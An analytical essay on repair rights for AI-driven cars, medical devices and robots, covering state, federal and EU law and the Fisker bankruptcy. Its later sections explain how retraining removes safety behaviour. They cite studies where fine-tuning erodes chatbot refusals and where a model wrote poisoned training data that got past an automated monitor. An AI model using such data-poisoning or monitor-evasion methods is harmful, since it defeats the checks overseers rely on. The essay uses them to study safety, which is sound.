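Maine voters approved a similar law in 2023, and carmakers challenged it for a similar reason. The law relied on an independent entity to develop and administer access to vehicle data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body, called that entity "a critical prerequisite for compliance" in *Challenges to Maine Data Law* and said that it did not exist. According to Seyfarth's *OEMs Seek to Enjoin Enforcement of Maine Right to Repair Act* (2025), the Alliance sued on 31 January 2025 but did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which would have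 suspended the law during the case. The court then put the case on hold, first while a working group studied how to implement the law and later while the state's politicians argued over amending it.

In January 2026 Governor Janet Mills vetoed a bill that would have significantly changed the text voters approved. In April she signed LD 2211, which keeps most of the original duty to share telematics data with owners and the workshops they authorise. It clarifies that independent workshops must get the same data as authorised dealers, gives manufacturers until 1 September 2027 to introduce the access platforms, and creates a Motor Vehicle Right to Repair Commission to oversee compliance. The extra time weakens the carmakers' complaint that the deadline was impossible, but the commission does not by itself provide a secure system for authorising thousands of workshops. On 14 August the Alliance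 told the court that it would continue its challenge and file an amended complaint by 2 October.

The federal REPAIR Act (H.R. 1566), introduced in February 2025, would have extended much of the Massachusetts approach nationwide. As Bigelow and Wilson explain, manufacturers would have had to give the data a vehicle generates to its owner and anyone the owner designated, at the same time, by the same method and at the same cost as to dealers. If the car could transmit that data wirelessly, owners and their workshops would have been entitled to receive it that way.

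The House Energy and Commerce Committee removed the provisions on telematics and wireless data before it advanced the proposal on 21 May 2026. The narrower version is part of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which deals separately with the calibration of driver-assistance sensors. It would turn the carmakers' existing voluntary agreements into law and let the FTC enforce them. This would improve on a voluntary promise because a workshop could complain to the FTC if a manufacturer refused it a calibration procedure. The narrower version would not help workshops get fault warnings from their customers' cars.

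The bill had not become law by late August, and at that time Bigelow and Wilson were unsure whether it would find support in the last months of the session. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

White House action on repair has so far focused on vehicle emissions systems. On 29 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum supporting people's ability to repair their own vehicles, according to Reuters' *Trump signs memo making it easier for Americans to fix own vehicles* (2026). The memorandum, whose title includes the phrase "Freedom to Fix", does not cover driver assistance. It directed the Environmental Protection Agency to clarify which emissions repairs and replacement parts the law allows, and the agency issued guidance two days later. These measures may help a farmer whose tractor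 has shut down because of a faulty exhaust sensor, but they give workshops no new access to driver-assistance parts such as braking cameras.

### European rules and the Carglass case

Regulation 2018/858 sets rules that a car must meet before a manufacturer can sell it in the European Union. Since September 2020, it has required manufacturers to give independent operators "unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory" access to diagnostic and repair information, tools and the relevant software downloads. The information covers reprogramming as well as mechanical repair. Manufacturers can charge reasonable and proportionate fees for access.

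The regulation avoids one weakness of the Massachusetts act, because a manufacturer cannot escape the duty to share repair information by having no dealers. It covers the information a manufacturer uses for its own repairs and maintenance as well as the information it gives to authorised repairers. It would cover the procedure for reloading a braking model, but probably not the data and tests that engineers used to build the model, since those are for design rather than repair.

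A case over diagnostic gateways tested how far manufacturers could restrict this access on cybersecurity grounds. Carglass, which replaces windscreens, and the German workshop chain ATU sued the carmaker FCA Italy in Cologne. FCA's gateway let independent workshops make changes through the diagnostic port only if they registered, bought a subscription and connected their tool over the internet to a server chosen by FCA. This was a serious obstacle for windscreen fitters, who need write access for calibration. FCA argued that it needed these controls to protect its vehicles from attack.

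The German court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled against FCA in October 2023 (case C-296/22). The judges held that a manufacturer may not place conditions on access, including write access, beyond those in the regulation. If manufacturers could add their own conditions, they could make access impossible in practice.

The ruling interpreted the regulation's text and did not find that an open port is safe. It also concerned technicians who connect a tool to a car in front of them, which is a much smaller risk than the remote commands that worried NHTSA. Legislators can still add security conditions to the regulation, as the EU did in 2021 for anti-theft functions. Workshops that want security-related information about locks and immobilisers, and the employees who use it, now need approval from an accredited body, so manufacturers do not decide which of their competitors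 get access.

Remote data falls under a different law, the EU's Data Act. Since September 2025 it has let owners of connected products, including cars, have the products' data sent to a third party such as a repairer. The right covers access to data but not sending commands, much like the division between remote reading and local writing that Massachusetts did not adopt. It also excludes much of what a manufacturer infers from the data with complex proprietary algorithms. A repairer might therefore get a camera's fault codes and temperature but not the model's estimate that a shape was a pedestrian, which could be the most useful clue to why the car failed to brake.

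The EU's general repair directive, which member states have had to apply since 31 July 2026, is of little use for safety-critical AI because its product list includes no cars, medical devices or industrial robots. The directive requires manufacturers to repair listed products on request, even after the legal guarantee ends. It also restricts contract terms and software that obstruct repair, unless the manufacturer has a legitimate and objective reason for them. The listed products are washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, tumble dryers, vacuum cleaners, electronic displays, phones and tablets, servers, welding equipment, and products with light-transport batteries, such as e-bikes.

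### Exemptions and enforcement

American state repair laws often define covered products broadly enough to include safety-critical machines, but then exempt them. Minnesota's law, for example, covers any hardware that depends on digital electronics to function, a definition that would include infusion pumps and cars as well as laptops. The law firm Faegre Drinker counted 13 states with some form of repair law in July 2026, including nine with laws on consumer electronics. At least five of those nine exempt both motor vehicles and medical devices.

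| State | Exemptions relevant to safety-critical devices | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Motor vehicles, medical devices other than wheelchairs, industrial equipment | Private lawsuits; no civil penalties |
| Kansas (from July 2027) | Motor vehicles, medical devices, heavy equipment | Attorney general; injunctions only |
| Minnesota | Cars, medical equipment, farm equipment | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
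| New York | Cars, medical devices, commercial and industrial electrical equipment | Attorney general, $500 per violation; limited lawsuits by authorised repairers |
| Oregon | Cars, medical devices | Attorney general; $1,000 a day from July 2027 |

Oregon and Washington have also banned parts pairing, but both exempt cars from their electronics laws. The bans therefore don't help a mechanic who cannot get a salvaged camera to work in another car of the same model.

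Powered wheelchairs are the main exception to the pattern. A fault can throw the user into the road, yet four states have passed laws that open them to independent repair. Maryland requires manufacturers to provide software tools free of charge, and the tools must work without an internet connection or the manufacturer's authorisation. Nevada lets manufacturers offer certification training to independent repairers but forbids them to require it for access. This stops manufacturers from using training fees to keep competitors out, but it also means the law does not ensure that repairers know how to test the brakes after a repair.

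States have done little to enforce any of these laws. In late August 2026 Karl Bode, who writes about technology policy, said he had yet to see any state enforce any part of the new repair laws, some of which were four or five years old (Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026)). This is partly because of how the laws are written. Most of the newer ones let only the attorney general enforce them, so a workshop cannot sue. Texas requires the attorney general to give a manufacturer written notice and 30 days to correct a violation before acting, and Texas and Kansas let manufacturers offer a refund or a replacement product instead of supplying repair materials.

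Before suing under the Massachusetts act of 2013, a workshop must notify the manufacturer and wait 30 days. Its complaint must show that it tried to make the repair with the information on the manufacturer's website, and that it had obtained and used the manufacturer's diagnostic tool. A small garage with a customer waiting for a car is more likely to send the job to a dealer than to sue. The 2020 law removed these steps for owners and authorised workshops that cannot get mechanical data.

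Colorado allows private lawsuits under its right-to-repair law, and Acme Revival, a company that connects customers with electronics technicians, filed the first in August 2026, according to Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026). It sued three manufacturers of payment terminals, meeting-room cameras and digital film equipment over access to parts, tools, manuals and software. Colorado has also had a repair law for farm machinery since 2023, but the order that is to open Deere's repair tools nationwide came from an FTC lawsuit under competition law.

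## What happens when outsiders cannot repair

A workshop that cannot get the software for a job usually sends the car to a dealer, so the owner waits for a second appointment and often pays more. Wiens and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Massachusetts dealers charged 36% more than independent workshops for the same work. They also mapped Nissan dealers and found that more than a million Americans live over 100 miles from the nearest one. If the fault is in a braking camera, the owner may drive without automatic braking until the dealer has a free slot.

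Owners who do their own repairs can end up worse off than before. TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026) describes a Ford Ranger Raptor owner who replaced a faulty anti-lock brake module, then bought Ford's diagnostic software and an adapter. The software required professional security credentials to reset the anti-theft system. Without them, the truck would either fail to start or cut out when the owner shifted into drive.

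### The "Closing Shop" survey

*Closing Shop*, published by Wiens and colleagues in November 2026, gives the most detailed recent estimate of these costs. The researchers surveyed independent workshops across the United States, compared manufacturers' software prices, read the contracts that mechanics must accept, and built a model of the time and money involved. All three work for organisations that campaign for repair rights, and one of these, iFixit, also sells parts and tools.

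The finding that 88% of mechanics had turned away work for lack of software includes anyone who did so at least once in the past year. It does not distinguish a workshop that lost one job from one that loses a job every day.

The report's headline cost of $12 billion a year is the product of several estimates. About one in five repairs at independent workshops needs the manufacturer's software. For those jobs, mechanics gave a median estimate of 1.25 hours spent buying access, downloading, logging in and waiting. Across the country that comes to 83 million hours a year, the working time of about 42,000 technicians. TechSpot reports that the calculation uses a typical workshop rate of $140 an hour, which gives about $11.6 billion before rounding, excluding subscription fees.

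This probably overstates the loss. Mechanics estimated the hours rather than timing the jobs, and the $140 a customer pays covers rent and equipment as well as wages. A technician waiting for a download can sometimes work on another car. Dealers' technicians also have to download software, so only the extra time that independent workshops spend comes from being outsiders.

Mechanics may also have known what the people asking hoped to hear. Ferraina (2026), a workshop owner in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote in a March trade forum post, *Right to Repair Survey*, that a man who worked on the right to repair had brought him a survey from PIRG, one of the three organisations behind *Closing Shop*. Ferraina said he did not have many problems but barely worked on German cars any more because reprogramming took so long. It is unclear from his post whether this was the survey used in *Closing Shop*.

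Research for the Auto Care Association found the same pattern but put the cost of data restrictions to independent workshops much lower, at $3.1 billion a year, according to Auto Service World. In the same research, 51% of workshops said they sent up to five vehicles a month to dealers. The association has its own interest in repair laws. 404 Media's *The Car Repair Apocalypse Could Soon Be Upon Us* cites interviews by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress and has no such stake. Nine of the 14 workshops it interviewed described limits on vehicle data. The restrictions are clearly common, but estimates of their cost differ several-fold.

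Better access would not recover all of the lost time. In the Auto Care Association's *Repair Shop Trends Amidst a Challenging Consumer Environment* (2026), workshops said roughly half of incoming vehicles needed programming. Their common complaints included incompatible equipment and software bugs, which would also affect workshops with full access.

### Fisker's orphaned cars

When a carmaker fails, owners may have no dealer to send their cars to. Fisker had sold thousands of Ocean SUVs when it went bankrupt in June 2024. A volunteer quoted by InsideEVs said some then sat in driveways for six months, unable to move. A bankruptcy law professor told Green Car Reports that the bankrupt company had no obligation to update the cars' software.

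Owners had begun organising shortly before the filing. Besides having the software reverse-engineered, the Fisker Owners Association grew to about 4,000 members and helped assemble a first network of 21 US service centres. *‘Right to repair’ is coming to cars* (Hong, 2026) counted 19 centres in July 2026. Members taught each other to install firmware, and in Europe skilled volunteers travelled to repair other owners' cars.

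The association also negotiated for the car's software. American Lease, a New York company that rents cars to ride-hailing drivers, was buying roughly 3,200 unsold Oceans for about $46 million when Fisker said it could not move the vehicles' data to another server. American Lease objected in court, then agreed to pay another $2.5 million for technical support. *Fisker Ocean EVs Will Remain Cloud-Connected After All* (Dnistran, 2024) reported that under the plan the association would get the car's core software, Fisker's diagnostic tools, an engineering help desk and five years of connectivity.

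Much of this depended on an unsigned arrangement. Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company* reports that American Lease later asked the association to pay 58% of the running costs but refused to provide itemised invoices. After the two sides fell out, private owners lost their remote connection and cloud features, and the dispute blocked a pending software recall.

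The recalls show how long safety fixes took. One was for brake-module software that could unexpectedly reduce regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car by acting as a generator. According to Fisker's figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V623* (2026), 1,703 of the 7,745 affected cars had the remedy by early October 2024, 3,503 by late January 2025, 7,549 three months later, and all of them by January 2026. These counts include cars that were inspected and needed no fix, and cars returned to inventory. Fisker said another recall, for loss of drive power, required an over-the-air update to all 7,145 Oceans built in 2023. Such updates can reach cars only while somebody pays for the connection.

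Before Fisker closed, its engineers hurried to put the recall fixes and other changes into one last software update, which some owners said left their cars inoperable. Bloomberg's *Why NYC has a fleet of new EVs from a dead carmaker* reports that indiGO Technologies, a start-up working for American Lease, split the update into three parts and then had less trouble installing it. IndiGO did this using American Lease's access to Fisker's software.

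The accounts by Bloomberg, Electrek and Hong describe no independent safety test of the association's updates. US law does not require a regulator to approve car software before release, since manufacturers certify their own vehicles. So far the lack of outside review has probably mattered less than it might, because much of the owners' work concerns keys, entertainment and diagnostics. For example, the Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026* (2026) mentions an update that makes the key fob more reliable. Magna, which built the car, and other suppliers wrote the core driving software, and Electrek says that owners cannot simply make their own versions of it.

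Some of the remaining faults affect safety. In American Lease's cars, an oversensitive driver-monitoring camera sometimes shifts the car into park when the driver turns around. Bloomberg also reports that drivers swap tips for living with the cars' quirks. Covering the camera would stop the false alarms, but it would also prevent the car from detecting that the driver had fallen asleep.

Outsiders are also trying to add a driver-assistance feature that Fisker advertised but never delivered. In July 2026, Dnistran's *The Fisker Ocean May Finally Get Hands-Free Driving* reported that comma.ai was testing its system on an Ocean. The prototype could steer but not brake or accelerate, and comma.ai had not released the software. The prototype uses comma.ai's own cameras and computer instead of the Ocean's sensors, so comma.ai can avoid repairing Fisker's unfinished system. It still sends commands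 through the car's internal network.

According to the association's guide, buyers should expect no factory warranty, and some cars have permanently stopped working. Windscreens are scarce, and insurers have written off cars after minor accidents.

### Argus II and ReWalk

Patients can lose an ability, such as sight or walking, when a manufacturer stops supporting their medical device. Argus II was an implant that gave people with a degenerative eye disease a crude form of artificial vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processor worn on the body, which turned them into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. Its manufacturer, Second Sight, stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that more than 350 people had the company's implants. When one of them,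 Jeroen Perk, broke his processor, Second Sight could not help and he had to find a replacement elsewhere.

Michael Straight, a former jockey paralysed in a riding accident, had used his ReWalk exoskeleton for about ten years when a faulty battery connection in its wrist-worn controller disabled it. Koebler (2024) reported in *Paralyzed Jockey Loses Ability to Walk After Manufacturer Refuses to Fix Battery* that the manufacturer no longer serviced machines more than five years old. The exoskeleton had cost about $100,000. The company repaired it after his case attracted publicity.

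Neither case involved an AI model. Argus II used conventional image processing, and Straight's exoskeleton detected how far he leaned, then moved his legs through programmed steps. The two cases are evidence about spare parts and support. An AI model would have been another thing to maintain, but Straight needed only a small electrical repair.

### Models that age

A model that nobody retrains can lose accuracy even when every part of the device works. If electric scooters become common after a manufacturer trains a braking model, it may recognise scooter riders less reliably than it recognises cyclists.

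To measure how common such losses are, Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from fields including healthcare, transport and weather, then tested them on later data. Performance deteriorated over time in 91% of cases. These models were much simpler than those that interpret camera images in cars, so we cannot use the figure to estimate how quickly a pedestrian detector's performance would decline.

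In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on patients from the following nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital alarm set to sound at a predicted risk of 20% would have sounded for more and more patients whose true risk was lower, and nurses might have learned to ignore it.

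A hospital that has the model's predictions and the patients' outcomes could correct this error by rescaling the output, without retraining. It would still need permission and credentials to change the device. A model that can no longer detect something is harder to fix, because rescaling cannot restore information the model missed. Fixing it usually requires retraining, which most outsiders cannot do.

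### Security flaws and hurried patches

Exclusive control of repair also means only the manufacturer can fix security flaws. Until the manufacturer releases a patch, a hospital with a vulnerable infusion pump can either disconnect the pump from the network or accept the risk. AI makes waiting more dangerous because it helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster.

Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. If a manufacturer patches its current pumps but no longer updates an older model that shares their code, attackers may learn from the patch how to break into the older pumps. AI probably makes this comparison faster.

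But organisations can also do damage by patching too quickly. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to such patching. One attributed case is little evidence of how often hurried patches fail. But a failed patch on a ventilator could do far more harm than one on an email service, which is a reason to test ventilator patches for longer, even while attackers are looking for the flaw.

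AI coding agents might let outsiders write the missing patches. Agents can already rewrite large programs when they have the source code and tests to check the new version, but independent repairers usually have neither. Electrek reports that human volunteers mapped the Ocean's internal networks and worked out how to read its fault codes. Agents would probably reduce the labor this kind of work takes, though that is an inference. Someone would still have to know what the brake controller must do, test on real hardware that the patch is safe, and get the car to accept it.

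### Support periods, deposited code and keys

A minimum support period requires the manufacturer to provide updates for a set time. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, generally requires at least five years of security updates unless the product's expected life is shorter. It covers many robots but excludes cars and medical devices that fall under their own EU rules. Even if it had applied to Straight's exoskeleton, five years would have been too short. A support period also doesn't help owners once the manufacturer runs out of money, as Fisker did, unless the law required the company to set funds aside beforehand.

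Source-code escrow is better suited to bankruptcy. The manufacturer gives a copy of its code to a neutral custodian, who releases it if the company fails or ends support. The manufacturer has to deposit the code early, because creditors can claim it as an asset if the company goes bankrupt. Dnistran reported that Fisker's creditors would get the rights to its intellectual property.

A useful deposit must also include the programs that turn the code into firmware, the manufacturer's tests, and any code that suppliers wrote. For an AI device, it must include the model's weights and, if anyone is to retrain the model properly, the training data. That data may include confidential medical records. The custodian can check whether the deposit is complete by building the firmware from it and running the tests.

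Electrek argues that a failed manufacturer's software should be released to the public. This would help volunteers, but attackers could study the code too, and nobody would have a duty to fix the flaws they found. Releasing it only to a maintainer with that duty would be safer, although somebody would have to pay for the work. Neither arrangement would have produced a new processor for Perk's implant. For that, patients would have needed a stock of spare parts, or the designs and a company willing to manufacture the parts.

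Deposited code is of little use on a device that only runs signed code unless somebody can sign it. Publishing the secret key would solve this, but it would also let anyone sign malicious software for every device that trusts the key. The manufacturer could more safely issue a final update that makes the device accept a successor's key, or lets an owner add a new key while physically present. The manufacturer has to sign that update too, so it must prepare the update before closing.

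## How changing a model can remove safety behaviour unnoticed

A maintainer who has the deposited code, the weights and a signing key can change a device's model, but may remove a safety behaviour in the process. The loss is easy to miss because the device keeps working, shows no fault code and may score better in tests.

### Why new training erases old behaviour

In a conventional program, a programmer can often edit one function without touching the others. A neural network that interprets camera images uses many of the same parameters to recognise pedestrians, cyclists, road signs and shadows, so retraining it for one purpose can change its response to everything else. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

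Suppose a simple braking model detects only two things, a dark upright patch and visible limbs, and rates each from 0 to 1. It multiplies the patch rating by 0.7 and the limb rating by 0.6, adds the results, and brakes if the total is above 0.5. The car keeps braking for shadows, so a workshop retrains the model on recordings of shadows and of pedestrians in daylight. The training lowers the patch multiplier from 0.7 to 0.4 and leaves the limb multiplier unchanged.

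| What the camera sees | Patch rating | Limb rating | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56, brakes | 0.32, does not brake |
| Pedestrian by day | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96, brakes | 0.78, brakes |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes at night | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68, brakes | 0.44, does not brake |

The retrained model handles everything in the workshop's recordings correctly, but it no longer brakes for the pedestrian at night. A multiplier of 0.55 would have fixed the shadows and still scored that pedestrian at 0.56. Nothing made the training stop at that value, because training only reduces the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on the examples supplied. The recordings included nobody walking at night, so failing to detect such pedestrians didn't increase the loss.

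A workshop that records a month of ordinary driving to fix a problem with shadows will collect thousands of examples of shadows but could easily fail to record anyone crossing an unlit road in dark clothes.

### When the average score improves

A model can lose safety behaviour even when its overall score improves. Suppose a manufacturer's old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right and the retrained one gets 9,600. The retrained model may still fail some cases that the old one got right, and comparing the two models case by case would show which ones.

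| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 |

The new model fixed 250 old errors and made 150 new ones, which machine-learning researchers call negative flips. If the new errors are scattered across the test set and no worse than the ones they replaced, the update is probably worth having.

But suppose the test set contains 400 pedestrians at night, of whom the old model detected 380, and all 150 new errors fall in this group. If the new model fixes none of the old errors there, it detects only 230 of the 400. Its miss rate for pedestrians at night rises from 5% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on everything else rises from 95% to 97.6%. The change doesn't show in the average because a missed pedestrian and needless braking for a shadow each count as one error.

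Anyone with both models and the labelled test cases can quickly list the 150 new errors. An independent repairer often has no such test set, and a repairer whose test set includes very few pedestrians at night could miss the problem even when comparing the models case by case.

### Experiments on language models

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models, programs that generate text. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so researchers can count how many of these requests a chatbot still refuses after fine-tuning.

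In an early demonstration, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular collections of ordinary questions and helpful answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5. One pass through a collection called Alpaca raised the share of replies scored 5, the most harmful, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second collection, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect.

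Safety fell further in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others, so even an average over harmful requests understated the worst losses. Larger adjustments at each training step and smaller batches of examples also generally made Llama-2 less safe, so two workshops could use the same data and produce devices with different risks.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether such measurements are repeatable. They fine-tuned two small models, a Llama and a Mistral, on 14,624 examples from each of the same two collections, after removing all safety-related questions. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled.

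The share rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise varied with the random seed. A Llama model trained for four passes on Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. A regulator that approves a retrained model should therefore approve the exact parameter file that goes into the device, because repeating the same training may produce a less safe model.

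Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage than training on answers written by people, so most of the damage seems to come from the new content rather than the fine-tuning process. This is a problem for repair because people usually retrain a device when its surroundings have changed and it needs to learn something new.

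Testing a model with text alone can also understate how much safety behaviour it has lost. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that reads both images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist stereotypes. They then asked it unrelated questions, generating three answers to each, and an automated judge scored the worst answer for harm from 0 to 100. The average score was 41 on text-only questions and 71 on questions with a picture.

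The gap was more striking with a lighter form of fine-tuning that adjusted fewer parameters. The model then scored 1 on text, about the same as the original model, but 39 on pictures. The paper gives the same picture score for a different experiment, in which 10% of the data was harmful, so one of the two may be a copying error. The training data was deliberately harmful, so we can learn little from the study about honest retraining. But it does suggest that someone who tests a robot's model only with typed questions could approve one that behaves badly when it uses its camera.

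A separate experiment in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this. A model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it had to answer a question about a picture, but only 9.7% when it had to point out an object in one. Robots that pick things up depend on being able to locate objects this way.

### Experiments on robots

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and instructions and output movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and fine-tune it on recordings of robots doing tasks. The model already loses some of its earlier knowledge in this first round of fine-tuning.

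*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot models on 1,720 questions in 12 categories. A simulated arm answered each question by placing a cube on one of two pictures, so guessing would score about 50%. Most of the models scored between 86% and 91% on colours but close to 50% on subjects such as emotions, time and traffic. The vision-language models they were built from scored roughly 20 to 40 points higher in most categories. For example, OpenVLA scored 46% on traffic, while Prismatic, the model it was built from, scored 76%.

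The comparison is imperfect because the original models were tested differently, by answering in text whether a named picture was visible and where it was. PaliGemma, which the robot model π0 is based on, scored only 47% on colours this way, while π0 scored 86%. The text test therefore probably underestimated PaliGemma's knowledge of colours. The study also measures knowledge rather than safety behaviour, although a delivery robot that can no longer interpret traffic signs would be a safety problem.

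Kachaev and colleagues then looked for the missing knowledge inside the robot models by training simple classifiers to predict the right answer from each layer's internal signals. The middle layers often contained this information, but it faded towards the layers that produce movements. This suggests that a robot may still hold the information needed to tell two things apart but fail to act on it, so a repairer has to test what the robot does.

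One of their experiments resembles what an outside firm might do. They fine-tuned OpenVLA again on a small set of pick-and-place tasks, and its score on colours fell from 89% to 82%. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the score hardly changed.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured dangerous actions directly in *HazardArena*. They built pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in danger, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooker, and fine-tuned four robot models on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous versions, which were not in the training data.

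Chen and colleagues then put π0 on a real robot arm and ran 100 trials of each instruction. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In the worst case, it carried out an unsafe handover to a soft mannequin standing in for a baby in 82% of trials. The robots had become more dangerous because they were more competent, not because they had lost an earlier tendency to refuse. A workshop that retrains a robot to grip better could raise the risk in the same way, even if every existing safety behaviour survives.

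Rule-violation rates also depend on competence, because a robot that does nothing breaks no rules. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports these rates for three robot models before and after fine-tuning on data annotated for safety. The share of runs with violations fell from 22.3% to 17.5% for π0.5, but rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA. Among runs in which the robot engaged with its task, the rate fell for all three models. Many of the runs before fine-tuning had been safe only because the robot had not engaged. People near the robot are still exposed to the overall rate, which rose for two of the three models.

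A record of completed tasks would not show the problem either, because between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned model's successful runs broke a safety rule.

### Smaller changes

A repairer can also weaken a safety behaviour without retraining anything. The car in the earlier example brakes when the model's estimates exceed a threshold of 0.9 for three camera frames in a row. As the car approaches someone, the estimates rise through 0.88, 0.91, 0.93, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, so the car brakes at the fourth frame. If a workshop raises the threshold to 0.95 to reduce false alarms, the car brakes at the seventh. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, it travels about four metres further before braking.

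Raising the probability threshold at which a car brakes for pedestrians makes it brake later but leaves the model unchanged, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Retraining the model can also delay braking, even if the threshold stays the same, because the new model may give lower probabilities than the old one for the same pedestrians.

Compression is another risk. An engineer who has to fit a model onto a cheaper chip, or onto a substitute for a discontinued one, may store each parameter with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values, four allow 16 and two allow four. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly. In the toy braking model, a pedestrian who scores 0.96 will almost certainly stay above the 0.5 threshold, but one who scores 0.52 may not. People who are far away, partly hidden or badly lit are more likely to score near the threshold, so compression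 could make the car miss some of them while barely changing its average accuracy.

The experimental evidence on this point is indirect. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kumar and others suggesting that language models with two-bit parameters had more safety weaknesses than those with four or eight bits. That work concerns chatbots and extreme compression, so it does not show how a braking model would respond to milder compression.

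A replacement sensor can make a car less safe even when it is aimed perfectly. Suppose a workshop fits a cheaper camera that produces more noise in the dark. In the toy model with its original multipliers, the pedestrian at night scored 0.8 for the dark patch and 0.2 for limbs. If noise reduces these scores to 0.55 and 0.1, the total falls from 0.68 to about 0.45 and the car does not brake. The two cameras may perform equally well by day, so an afternoon test drive would not reveal the difference.

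### Why screening the training data is not enough

A regulator who inspects training data before it is used can catch mislabelled images and crude sabotage, but may miss data that makes a model less safe. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets contained little that an inspector would object to, yet training on them still made models less safe. The omissions from the data mattered more than its contents, and an inspector can notice an omission only by knowing which behaviours the old model had.

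Data can also have effects that its content doesn't suggest. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on two sets of unusual but non-malicious preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Counting only coherent answers, the model gave misaligned answers, meaning ones at odds with human interests, to 5.9% of unrelated questions after the aesthetic training and 4.5% after the scatological training. These rates are low but comparable to the 4.0% that other researchers found after training on deliberately bad code.

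Deliberate sabotage is even harder to screen out. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training examples meant to misalign a small research model while getting past an automated monitor like those Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers deliberately gave it an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic uses screening as only one of several defences. The experiment therefore does not measure how often honest workshops would produce such data, but it shows that a determined attacker who can test data against an inspector's software may eventually get past it.

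Inspectors who check each batch of data separately may also miss harmful combinations. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that flawed examples can have little effect on their own and a much larger one once someone adds good examples. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits, using some flawed examples, and it misread 9.8% of test digits that carried a particular visual mark. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images to the same flawed examples, it misread 60.5% of the marked digits. It almost never made this error on digits without the mark, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault.

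The classifier was tiny and the researchers had designed the flaw, so we don't know how often this happens by accident. It could plausibly happen if, for example, all the mislabelled images in a workshop's data came from one camera with a scratched lens. Combining that data with a manufacturer's clean images might make the error worse. An inspector who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself can underestimate the harm it will do in a larger training set.

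Examining the model's internal signals may reveal misalignment before behavioural tests do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports experiments that mixed correct and incorrect training data. In these experiments, an internal feature linked to misalignment became active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, but behavioural tests found misalignment only when the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. This early warning could be valuable to a repairer, but someone first has to identify the right feature in that particular model, and the repairer needs access to the weights.

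### Ways to keep the old behaviour

Developers can prevent much of this loss, most simply by including examples of the safety behaviour in the new training data. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot declined a dangerous task, the real arm's completion of dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. Its completion of safe tasks rose slightly, from 46.0% to 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly on tasks whose safe and dangerous versions looked very similar.

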